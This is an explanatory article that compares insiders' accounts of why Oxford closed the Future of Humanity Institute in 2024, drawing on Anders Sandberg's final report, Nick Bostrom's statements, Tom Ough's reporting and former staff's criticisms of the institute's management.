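# How insiders explain the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: Anders Sandberg's final report and Nick Bostrom's statements

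## What was the institute, and who has described its end from inside?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied what could wipe out humanity, what technology might turn people into, and how to think rigorously about such questions. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and was its director. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Bostrom and his longtime colleague Anders Sandberg both blamed the administration of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), the department FHI belonged to. Much of what the public knows about the institute's last years comes from these two or from people who worked with them, so it matters what position each was in and which of them was repeating the other.

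### From three researchers to forty staff

The institute's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. The journalist Tom Ough recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it went to Bostrom's project, enough to fund a few people for three years. The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), puts the initial funding from the school Martin endowed at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012.

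In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and Sandberg admits that some of the research was done to pay the bills. An EU project on the ethics of human enhancement came first, and the reinsurance company Amlin later paid for a study of whether insurers who all rely on the same catastrophe models might go wrong together.

FHI was best known for its work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the danger from machines far more intelligent than people, was a bestseller, and AI became one of the institute's main subjects. Other staff worked on engineered pandemics, copying brains into software, the moral standing of digital minds, and why nobody has found alien life. FHI also shared people and ideas with effective altruism, a movement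 that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the movement, was an early hire and stayed to the end.

After *Superintelligence* was published, FHI attracted donors, chiefly the foundation Open Philanthropy, and grew. According to Sandberg, it peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic, plus interns, summer fellows and academic visitors, and desks filled every gap in the office. By the time Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts, left in June 2022, headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, Ough reports.

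### Inside the Faculty of Philosophy

Martin's school supplied the early money, but the Faculty was FHI's administrative home. This arrangement made sense at first, because Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow there and FHI shared offices with another group of philosophers, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg* page lists Sandberg's first Oxford post, in 2006 and 2007, at the Uehiro Centre and dates his FHI fellowship only from 2007. Ough places him at an FHI desk from January 2006. Since the two groups shared offices and were not sharply separated, both accounts may well be right.

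Because FHI belonged to the Faculty, it could not complete an appointment or spend a grant by itself. Faculty staff assessed Sandberg at his interview in July 2005, and academics from outside the institute continued to sit on its appointment panels. According to Sandberg, their presence pushed FHI towards candidates whose work other academics would recognise. Grant money had to reach a Faculty account before the institute could use it. FHI also had to pay new staff on Oxford's pay scales, even if a donor was willing to pay more.

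FHI deliberately hired people on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that firing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so a short contract was the only way to take a chance on an unusual candidate. He guesses that about 30% of the people hired were offered an extension. Although he does not spell this out, the policy made FHI dependent on renewals and new hires, so an administration that stopped both could empty most of the institute without dismissing anyone.

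By the late 2010s FHI looked like an odd fit for a philosophy faculty. It was paying for doctoral students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Ough writes that the institute had grown larger than the Faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The first claim is hard to check because he gives no headcount for the Faculty. The second fits Sandberg's description, including his complaint that senior hires from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". FHI's largest team, which worked on the governance of AI, left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

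### The final report and the closing statement

Sandberg, who wrote the final report, is a futurist with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. He knew Bostrom before FHI through an online group of transhumanists (people who want technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans), and they lived in the same house during Sandberg's first years at Oxford. In 2024 he was writing about a long, friendly working partnership and the loss of his own workplace.

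In the preamble to his final report, Sandberg calls it an "epitaph" and an oral history from some of FHI's members, and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Colleagues gave him input, but he says the perspective is his own. FHI published the report itself, and its *Archived Papers* lists it as technical report #2024-1, in the same series as its papers on moral uncertainty and biological security.

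The report runs to 92 pages, but hardly any of them concern the closure. Research topics take up 33 pages, and the last 25 are photographs. The report covers the end of the institute in two paragraphs on page 19, in a chapter called "Final Years", followed by a quotation from Bostrom. Neither paragraph has a footnote, though the report has 155. A later five-page chapter, "Learnings", discusses what FHI did well, where it failed and how someone might build another. There are a few stray remarks elsewhere, such as a note in an appendix that staff lost the ability to update FHI's official website in 2022. The report is a rich history of ideas but a thin record of a dispute, since it names nobody in the Faculty and cites no letters or minutes.

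The closing statement is an unsigned, four-paragraph notice that appeared on the Future of Humanity Institute website from 16 April 2024, at an address outside the university's web domain. According to Ough, the remaining staff and some friends met at an Oxford pub, the Holly Bush, for what they now call FHI's wake. Ough writes that Ord gave the eulogy and afterwards put the statement online, but does not say who drafted it.

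The final report and the closing statement share some of their text. The first paragraph of the closing statement matches a paragraph near the front of the final report word for word, and both documents contain the sentence "Starting in 2020, the Faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring." The sentence about the end of the staff's contracts differs in a single verb. Sandberg's version says that in late 2023 the Faculty "announced" it would not renew them, while the Future of Humanity Institute version says it "decided" this. "Decided" claims slightly more, since a body can announce a decision that someone else took. Apart from that difference, the closing statement gives no independent account of the freeze or the non-renewal.

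The report and the announcement also came out together, as a forum user, Pablo (2024), told readers on 17 April in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a post named after the report. Oxford's research archive gives the report itself, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a deposit date of 12 April, four days before the closure, although the circulating text describes the closure in the past tense. Either Sandberg changed the file later or, more probably, staff knew the date and wrote ahead of it. The news surprised some outsiders more than it did people close to the institute. In *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of a blog FHI had helped to start, one commenter thought it fairly accurate to think of FHI as having already been closed for a few months.

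### Bostrom's statements and Ough's interviews

Bostrom's testimony is more scattered. He sent an email to the *Guardian* in April 2024, days after the closure. He also supplied the quotation that follows Sandberg's two paragraphs, which praises the "heroic efforts" of FHI's own administrators and takes a jab at the calibre of "typical university administrators", but gives no reason for the closure.

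The same report contains older evidence, a poem Bostrom wrote in 2018 about FHI's life at Oxford. In it he complains of "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules". The freeze began only in 2020, so hindsight cannot explain the complaint. But the poem is also affectionate. In the next lines, Bostrom writes that Oxford's inefficiency leaves "spaces and hiding places" where something as strange as FHI could grow, and he goes on to ask why not base it there.

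Bostrom's fullest remarks are in interviews with Ough, who spoke to him in 2024 and published the results in a magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, in *Asterisk*, and in a chapter of the 2025 book. Much of the wording is the same, so the chapter does not independently confirm the article. Only the article includes Bostrom's wish that he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. The chapter has more from critics, among them the former research scholar Carla Cremer.

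Ough comes closest to being an outside investigator. He adds quotes from Singh, the AI researcher Lewis Hammond, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, and unnamed staff. He also approached the Faculty and the university, but Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment, and the university answered his detailed questions with the general statement it had already issued. The detail in his account of the quarrel therefore comes overwhelmingly from FHI's people.

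For Sandberg's view of that quarrel, Ough draws on the final report. His quotations from their conversations are instead about the interview in the Ryle room, a mouse in the house where Sandberg and Bostrom lodged, and Sandberg's pleasure at being waylaid by an argument while his raincoat was still dripping. Bostrom is likewise the source both times for the story of the Yale law graduate who volunteered for menial office work, which appears in his quotation in the final report and at greater length in his interview for the chapter.

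*Asterisk* discloses in Ough's article that it receives money from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which was FHI's largest funder. Bostrom hosts the book chapter on his own website with Ough's permission, and the page with the closing statement now links to both of Ough's texts. These ties don't make the reporting unsound. The chapter is often sharply critical of Bostrom's management, so his hosting it suggests that he can tolerate its account of him, though not that he endorses every claim in it.

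Later interviews with Bostrom may not discuss the closure at all. He was a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking after FHI closed, and the episode summary covers utopia, consciousness and the simulation argument but mentions the end of FHI only in a line of biography.

### Who said "headwinds"?

Four phrases used to explain the closure are easy to confuse. "Administrative headwinds" comes from the closing statement. The word "headwinds" does not appear in the 92-page final report, so it is a mistake to quote it as Sandberg's. His phrase is "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom wrote "death by bureaucracy" in his email to the *Guardian*, and Singh said "death by a thousand paper cuts" in her interview with Ough. Some press reports got the source right, including 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, which credits "administrative headwinds"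 to the website.

The phrase "administrative headwinds" may be older than the statement. In a footnote, Ough quotes an FHI veteran who recalled a 2019 session at which staff listed things that might kill the institute. He said many of them wrote some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze, which began a year later. But he was recalling this after the closure, when the phrase was already in print, so he may have borrowed the wording from the statement. The list, if it survives, is in a private Google document.

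## What do Sandberg and Bostrom say Oxford did?

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the Faculty slowed FHI down for years, froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 refused to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The earlier slowdown is harder to describe precisely than the freeze or the non-renewals, partly because much of the evidence for it is anecdotes and jokes.

### Friction before 2020

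In his 2018 poem, Bostrom calls Oxford a "big creaky wheel" but says it shielded FHI's "unusual proclivities" from ridicule. Sandberg similarly compared Oxford to a coral reef full of nooks where colourful fish could hide, in a personal blog post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024). FHI was one such fish, he wrote in a passage that a reader copied into *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, but it "grew too big for its hole". If that is right, the trouble came with success, because a philosophy faculty that could overlook a group of four people could not overlook one of 40.

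The main complaint is about hiring. Sandberg objects that FHI had difficulty appointing senior people from other disciplines and could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background, by which he means postdocs from elite universities. He says this "practically blocked" some appointments of people from under-represented groups, though he describes no particular case. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, his book's chapter on FHI, Ough (2025) cites a former member of Bostrom's team who said the institute once lost a new hire because the Faculty was slow.

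Grants were slow too. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was how much work it took to get one small grant into FHI's account at the Faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that is more than three working days. Sandberg doesn't give the grant's date or size, and the administrator may well have chosen it because it was the worst case anyone could remember.

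Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018, but none describes a particular decision he made. That same year, FHI won its largest grant, launched a two-year programme for young researchers (the Research Scholars Programme) and began paying for doctoral students. Paperwork suddenly increased at the same time as the chair changed, so it's hard to tell which made relations worse.

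### The COVID-19 forecasts

The best-documented case of delay comes from the first summer of the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led Epidemic Forecasting, a project that provided analysis for officials in several governments. *How we failed* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the project's planned expansion never happened. Around June 2020, the team believed it could build a model that would warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead. It had estimates of how well different restrictions worked and how the virus varied with the seasons, and it had skilled forecasters to predict when governments would act. A large funder from outside effective altruism agreed to pay about $100,000.

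Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let Kulveit contract the forecasters in time. The team then tried to receive it through a charity, but the funder could not give to a charity it had not vetted, and vetting would have been too slow and costly for such a small donation. Effective altruist funders did not step in either.

Ough tells a shorter version in which the university is the only obstacle. Kulveit's account is more useful because he wrote it two years before FHI closed and blames the university, the funder and his own community. But he declares a conflict of interest, and his belief that the model would have been the best of its kind remains untested. The case is good evidence that Oxford's procedures were too slow for an emergency. It isn't evidence of the freeze's effects, because Ough dates the start of the freeze to months later.

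### The freeze

Sandberg dates the start of the hiring freeze only to 2020, while Ough places it in late 2020 and says it came as a shock to FHI. The freeze meant no new staff or research scholars. Ough attributes it to the university, whereas Sandberg blames the Faculty. Neither quotes the instruction or any reason given for it at the time.

Ough reports that the freeze eased now and then "on a negotiated basis", and the funder's records fit this. Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861 for the Research Scholars programme. According to its page on the 2018 award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, this later grant went through the University of Oxford and covered two years. So Oxford either made an exception to the fundraising freeze or accepted money for scholars who were already in post. A further $400,000 for FHI's administration went through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation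 UK, instead. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry dates that grant to November 2021. Open Philanthropy doesn't say why it avoided the university, but an outside charity was an obvious way to pay for help that FHI had trouble getting through the Faculty.

Because FHI's contracts were short, the hiring freeze did damage much faster than it would have in a department of mostly permanent staff, where little harm might be visible for years. Suppose the 40 people at FHI's peak had contracts averaging two and a half years, with end dates spread evenly. Sixteen contracts would then run out each year. If FHI extended 30% of them, as Sandberg estimates, about five people would stay and 11 would leave. In an ordinary year FHI would replace those who left and remain at 40. Under a complete freeze it would shrink to about 29 people after one year and 21 after two.

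The real decline was less regular than this. Senior researchers such as Sandberg and Ord stayed for well over a decade, and neither Sandberg nor Ough says whether the freeze also covered extensions. Still, the calculation helps explain why, according to Sandberg, FHI eventually lost its lead researchers and "especially" its junior ones because of the freeze. The young people on two-year posts were bound to leave first. Headcount grew after the 2018 grant, but by June 2022 it was back at its 2017 level.

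The staff who kept FHI running were also hard to replace. Tanya Singh, who sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that June, and the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours, according to Ough. By that autumn, FHI's seminars and salons were dwindling.

### The money FHI could not spend

The 2018 grant shows how a shortage of staff limited the money the institute could use. Open Philanthropy recommended awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years, mainly to recruit for the Research Scholars Programme and to hire and keep staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), which announced the gift that October, described it as the largest in the Faculty's history. The donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff.

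Sandberg says that "a large part" of the grant remained unspent but gives no figure. Some of it may never have reached Oxford. Open Philanthropy records a commitment of $12,250,810, around 70% of the maximum at the exchange rates of the time, and made the remainder conditional on successful hiring. Because of the freeze, FHI could not spend the money it had on new salaries or make the hires it needed to receive the rest.

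Sandberg also blames the Faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring, a problem he says predated the freeze. FHI was evidently struggling to use its donations to hire staff while it was still allowed to recruit. This makes the freeze seem less sudden than Ough's account suggests, and it is unclear how much of the money FHI would have managed to spend without it.

### Why GovAI left

Sandberg says GovAI left the university in 2021 "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty's administration had imposed. GovAI gave a different reason when it announced the move. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at the AI company DeepMind, and the university would not let him hold both posts. Because GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on a dual appointment, the team decided to leave.

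The same announcement does mention "much lower administrative overhead", but as one of the benefits of independence that the team had considered earlier. Another was that most of its members already worked outside Oxford. Later that year GovAI said its new structure gave it "greater flexibility" and allowed it to do more to build up its field. In the annual report for 2021, its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that leaving had made hiring, fundraising and running operations more flexible. The team could now hire and raise money, which the freeze prevented at FHI, and it had raised $3.8 million for the coming years.

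GovAI had reasons to be tactful. It was staying in the same building as FHI, Garfinkel was still an FHI research fellow, and some of the people it hoped to involve needed the university's approval. Irritation with the Faculty may well have counted for more than GovAI said in its announcement. But the team that left wrote the announcement at the time, and said that a particular event forced the decision. Sandberg was writing three years later and leaves Dafoe's new job out of his explanation, which is best read as giving part of the reason. GovAI also describes the refusal as coming from the university and doesn't mention the Faculty.

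### The rescue plans and the end

FHI's senior staff spent years looking for a solution. They got Open Philanthropy to ask the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, but by their own account the request was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. Ough describes several plans that the others discussed. One was for Bostrom to direct the research while a chief executive took over the management. Others were for FHI to join one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing, move to the Faculty of Physics, or leave the university altogether, as GovAI had done.

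Staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, so staying was partly their own choice. Appointing a chief executive would have kept FHI inside the Faculty and could have helped only if the Faculty then relaxed its restrictions. The proposed move to Physics got no further than talks with that faculty. FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it, but Ough doesn't say what the philosophers allegedly did, and he includes no account from the physicists. FHI was also without its director for part of 2023, because the university had suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had sent in 1996.

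The non-renewal of staff contracts came in late 2023. Sandberg reports it in one sentence and does not say how many people it affected, when their contracts were due to end or what reason the Faculty gave them. Some of those still at FHI seem to have known little about what would follow. The AI researcher Lewis Hammond told Ough that they were in a "weird limbo for ages". In March 2024, a university IT worker interrupted him at his desk to say that FHI was closing and he would have to return his computer. Hammond said he wasn't even surprised to hear it that way. His story doesn't contradict Sandberg's date, since staff could have learned that their contracts would lapse without learning when, or whether, the institute would close.

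Sandberg also had to give up his laptop. "A part of my extended mind was removed," he wrote in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*. After the staff left, the university forbade the other organisations in the building from using the empty room.

### Mismatch or malice?

One of the two explanations FHI's people give for the Faculty's conduct is that the two bodies worked too differently to share an administration. Sandberg says that FHI's quick and flexible approach didn't work with "rigid rules and slow decision-making". He uses the harsh word "suffocation", but never says that anyone in the Faculty wanted FHI to close.

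Bostrom told Ough that the Faculty had "a very different cultural mindset", formed by centuries of teaching the same subjects. In his imitation of how it thought about jobs, the Faculty has someone to teach ancient philosophy and will hire another when that person retires in 40 years. FHI wanted to follow whichever questions seemed most important at the moment and recruit accordingly. This was Bostrom's caricature of his opponents, and no one from the Faculty gives its view of hiring alongside it. But it identifies a real difference. A department that expects an appointment to last for decades has good reason to make it slowly and carefully, but that process is poorly suited to a two-year contract.

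The other explanation is that the Faculty obstructed FHI on purpose. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the measures around it were "designed to throttle their work". Bostrom also suggests this when he describes "more rules, dictated limitations, new procedures" in 2019 and 2020, all "instituted to throw sand into the gears". His phrase "death by bureaucracy" could fit either explanation. One former colleague wondered whether other academics were motivated by jealousy of FHI, but no example is given.

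The Faculty could have restricted FHI's fundraising and hiring because its office was overstretched, without wishing FHI any harm. Each new grant and employee created work for that office, and Sandberg himself says that its capacity was limited. Oxford later gave Bostrom a similar reason, saying that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. The staff still had grounds for suspicion, because FHI's money came from outside the Faculty and a ban on raising more of it makes little sense as a way to save money. Their agreement with one another shows how the restrictions felt from inside FHI, but it is weak evidence of what the Faculty intended, and none of them cites a letter, minute or remark from a Faculty member to support their suspicion.

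Bostrom told Ough he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020, even though it was then at its largest and had more money than ever. If he had closed it in 2019, FHI could not have issued its early warnings about COVID-19 or run its later programme on the moral status of digital minds, though that work might have happened elsewhere.

Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet when news of the closure came, and it was a relief. He had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out". In the same conversations he called the situation with the Faculty "intolerable" but, according to Ough, spoke gently of the individuals who worked there. He said he was now "a free man" and had had his "fill of academia".

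## What do insiders say the institute got wrong?

Sandberg spends three paragraphs on FHI's own mistakes, under the heading "Where we failed", some 40 pages after his account of the closure. He says that FHI neglected university politics, blundered in its dealings with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. The closing statement blames only the Faculty. Other former staff are more critical of FHI, and several of them criticize Bostrom by name.

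### What Sandberg concedes

Sandberg writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He argues that a group inside a larger organisation needs incentives that match its host's, and that both sides have to recognise the match. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A philosopher who judged FHI by its journal articles might well have wondered what the Faculty gained from hosting it.

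He also says that FHI made serious missteps "several times" because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. He gives no examples, but one may be FHI's appeal to the vice-chancellor, through Open Philanthropy, for more autonomy. FHI may have thought that a funder was well placed to explain what its grantee needed, but the Faculty could easily have seen the appeal as an attempt to bypass it, backed by a donor's money. Ough reports nothing from the vice-chancellor or the donor about the appeal.

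FHI's early habits suited a director and three researchers but no longer worked with 40 staff. Sandberg says an organisation has to replace its early informality gradually, without seizing up or failing to delegate, and he thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to do this. It held very few planning meetings and gave little weight to process or hierarchy, which he says sometimes backfired.

These concessions deserve some weight because Sandberg had no obvious reason to invent them. But he writes "we" almost throughout, names nobody, and never says that any of these mistakes led to the freeze or the closure. He also seems ambivalent, since a few paragraphs later he lists playing down "organizational politics" among the things that made FHI what it was.

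### A monthly meeting with Tom

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator from 2011 to 2015 and helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. After the closure, in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of why Oxford had turned against FHI, one commenter offered several unflattering theories, ending with "garden variety incompetence". Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he would expect incompetence of that sort on Bostrom's part in managing the relationship with the Faculty, and that it was probably the biggest single cause of the outcome. He later explained that he had repeated the commenter's phrase in frustration and would normally have worded it differently, but he stood by the claim.

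Ó hÉigeartaigh's best evidence is a story from 2011. When he arrived, FHI regarded the Faculty's head of administration, a man he thinks was called Tom, as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything it wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting Tom once a month to discuss FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, although FHI sometimes had to follow a process it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Its failure to do so had caused Tom a great deal of extra work. After the meetings began, Tom regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

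This account is first-hand, but it is one man's memory of events 13 years earlier. If he is right, FHI caused at least some of the obstruction it complained about in the early 2010s, and a monthly conversation was enough to fix it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is less informative about the institute's end. He left five years before the freeze, and he expects that by then the friction was too entrenched for this kind of repair. He says he was still working with Oxford on possible solutions in 2022, but doesn't say what they were. In an earlier forum comment, from 2023, he admitted knowing little about how later administrators had fared. His view that Bostrom's mistakes were the main cause of the closure is therefore partly an extrapolation from the years he saw.

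Ough quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", but leaves out the end of the sentence. Ó hÉigeartaigh went on to say that this was over administrative matters that he believed barely affected the research. He described Bostrom as unusually stubborn about a huge range of things, from fonts to expensive cups, and said that FHI treated too many of them as battles to win against the university. He said these battles used up both FHI's and the Faculty's time, as well as goodwill that FHI needed for more important requests.

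Ó hÉigeartaigh said Oxford's bureaucracy had behaved "very badly at points", but he thought it was roughly what anyone should expect of a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom knew this, chose to be there and benefited from Oxford's name, so Ó hÉigeartaigh thought he should either have learned to work within its constraints or moved elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh compared the later relationship with Oxford to a failing marriage, in which each side saw whatever the other did in the worst possible light.

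The minor offences that Ough lists fit this picture. University staff told FHI people off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Someone Ough doesn't name told him, as an example of a typical incident, that FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. One such incident would be no reason to close an institute, but it is easy to believe that a few dozen would make a finance officer slower to do FHI a favour.

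### Flynn and the argument on the forum

Carrick Flynn, who spent three and a half years at FHI, also had to manage its relations with the Faculty. He is the Yale law graduate in Bostrom's story, and his 308 emails were the basis for the joke about "the Oxford." He was blunter than Sandberg: "FHI died because Oxford killed it." But he called Ó hÉigeartaigh one of the unsung heroes who had kept the institute alive. He said he divided the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh, but didn't say how. He also said he gave his colleague's view weight even against his own experience.

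The two men's accounts may differ simply because they describe different years. Flynn was there when the AI governance programme started in 2017, after Ó hÉigeartaigh had left and when FHI was growing fast. Flynn compared the job to standing between a belt grinder and a bigger belt grinder.

Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that the workload harmed people. Flynn confirmed the 22-hour days that Bostrom mentions in his tribute to the administrators. He was deeply grateful for such efforts but uneasy about celebrating them, because they had damaged some of his colleagues' health, family lives and careers. Ó hÉigeartaigh was harsher, writing that in his time FHI praised administrators for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed "a clearly dysfunctional situation", and that this was one of his reasons for leaving. He added that the Faculty was not the only source of the workload.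 If so, FHI's own management was partly responsible for the long hours that Bostrom presents as evidence against the university.

Bostrom's main defender in the exchange was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and never worked at FHI. Habryka argued that FHI's history was more a success than a failure because it had kept its independence for longer than any comparable institute he could think of. He said he had repeatedly seen the university bully FHI, and he thought FHI should have fought back harder, for example by threatening to leave. He also attacked Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement, saying he thought the Cambridge centres where Ó hÉigeartaigh later worked had done more harm than good. Other readers objected that this attack was personal and that he had offered no evidence for it.

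Habryka then talked privately to other people who had been at FHI. Afterwards he wrote that he had more sympathy for the worry that people were rewriting history to make the university a bogeyman. He still thought some of the university's conduct was unreasonable, but he accepted that a "lack of empathy and practicality" towards it had hurt both sides. Others have only his word for what he heard, but his shift is still some evidence for the view of FHI's critic, because he had been the institute's most forceful defender in the debate.

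### The resignation letter

Owen Cotton-Barratt raised his criticisms while FHI still had time to act on them. When he resigned in August 2021, he wrote Bostrom a letter and shared it with FHI staff and some of the institute's allies. He later showed it to Ough, who found the criticism serious but gently worded. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that FHI had suffered because Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university.

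This is probably the best evidence of mismanagement, since a senior colleague wrote it from direct experience more than two years before the closure. Sandberg later admitted two of the same failings, problems with delegation and neglect of the university. Tanya Singh, an admirer of Bostrom's, supports the point about communication. She recalls that in five years at FHI, part of that time as his executive assistant, she knocked on his office door only seven or eight times, because staff knew how much he disliked losing his concentration.

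Someone passed the letter to the Faculty. Ough says it wasn't Cotton-Barratt but doesn't name the person. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", the product of an effective altruist culture of extreme openness, and that it "set us back administratively by about a year". He doesn't explain what it delayed. The freeze was already in place by then, so the letter can't have caused it. Presumably FHI was trying to negotiate an end to the freeze, and the Faculty now had a letter in which one of FHI's own leaders said that the director neglected the relationship. In Ough's account, Bostrom discusses the damage the letter did but doesn't answer its criticisms.

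Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had written the letter hoping to help the institute improve, and that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI".

### Other critics of Bostrom's leadership

Carla Zoe Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, was harsher. In Ough's paraphrase, she said that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden signs that something was wrong, much as a brain can ignore bodily signs of stress. She told Ough that one might want stubbornness in a philosopher, but perhaps not in the head of an institute that had to navigate a "deeply political" landscape. She gives no example of a sign that Bostrom ignored. Her criticism also goes well beyond administration, since she thinks that much of FHI's research was poor and possibly harmful.

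Miles Brundage, who had worked at FHI for two years, commented under his own name in 2023, when an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum called for Bostrom to step down. He praised Bostrom as a researcher and founder but wrote that he didn't think he knew anyone who considered Bostrom an asset as a manager. He softened this after reading Ó hÉigeartaigh's warmer recollections of an earlier period. His claim about what other people thought is hearsay, but anyone could check his other point, that FHI's website was displaying six-year-old news and had listed no new publications for a year. The staff's loss of access to the site in 2022 may excuse the missing publications, but the news was already years old by then.

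A research scholar at FHI from 2018 to 2020 added that its severe operational problems had been obvious to everyone. But the scholar had never heard anyone there say that Bostrom should leave, and doubted that FHI could function without him.

According to the anonymous post, the Faculty had frozen hiring until FHI sorted out its administrative problems. If that is true, FHI had some power to end the freeze. But the author cites no document and doesn't say how they knew, so the claim remains a rumour, though one that was circulating before the closure.

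### Did the research depend on ignoring procedure?

Bostrom's defenders can reasonably answer much of this by saying that universities push researchers towards safe topics, conventional hires and a lot of committee work. A more obliging director might have given way on one small thing after another until FHI was an ordinary ethics centre. On this view, FHI had to quarrel with the Faculty to do its research.

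Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts a good deal of this. In 2023 he wrote that FHI "couldn't have happened under anyone else", and that it took Bostrom's stubbornness to resist the pressure to be generic. But he objects that people lump together three different things as independence: intellectual vision, following the host's administrative procedures, and maintaining good relations with the host's staff. He thought FHI had to be uncompromising about the first but could have given way on most of the rest, and that an institute with such strange ideas had all the more reason to be easy to deal with in other respects.

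FHI's record during his years there supports his view. He met Tom every month during much of the time that Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, and FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Cooperating with the Faculty evidently didn't prevent the work that made FHI famous, though FHI was much smaller then and easier to look after.

The distinction doesn't fully refute the defence, because some procedures, including the hiring procedures Sandberg complains about, did affect the research. A friendly monthly meeting might have sped up an appointment, but it isn't clear that it would have persuaded a philosophy faculty to appoint a senior biologist or someone without the usual academic credentials. FHI had to contest those decisions, accept them or leave.

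Bostrom may also not have been able to choose his battles as neatly as Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted, since his vision and the rows over fonts came from the same temperament. But one former colleague told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules", and he seems to have obeyed the order not to contact his staff while he was suspended. In 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested appointing a co-director with real power, who would run the institute while Bostrom led the research. Ó hÉigeartaigh had done part of that job himself. By his own account, he regularly talked Bostrom out of ideas that would have annoyed the university for no good reason, and he found it stressful.

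## How does their account compare with Oxford's reason and with other explanations?

In public, Oxford has said only that it closed FHI after considering how best to organise its research. In its fullest statement, three sentences sent to Ough, Oxford said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had done so before deciding to close the institute. It praised FHI's contribution to an "emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

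A spokesperson gave the student newspaper Cherwell a slightly warmer text, calling the closure a "difficult decision" and thanking the research team (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). In *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a commenter copied out a longer version and fairly called it a "non-statement". Oxford does not criticise FHI, mention the freeze or explain what was wrong with the existing structure in either text.

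The spokesperson said that "Oxford University" had taken the decision, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom blame the Faculty. Both accounts could be right if the Faculty asked for the closure and the university agreed, but neither side explained to Ough how it happened.

Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this, but Oxford didn't answer his other questions either, so its silence confirms very little. Still, it would be an odd reason for Bostrom to invent, because it makes Oxford look better than his own explanation does.

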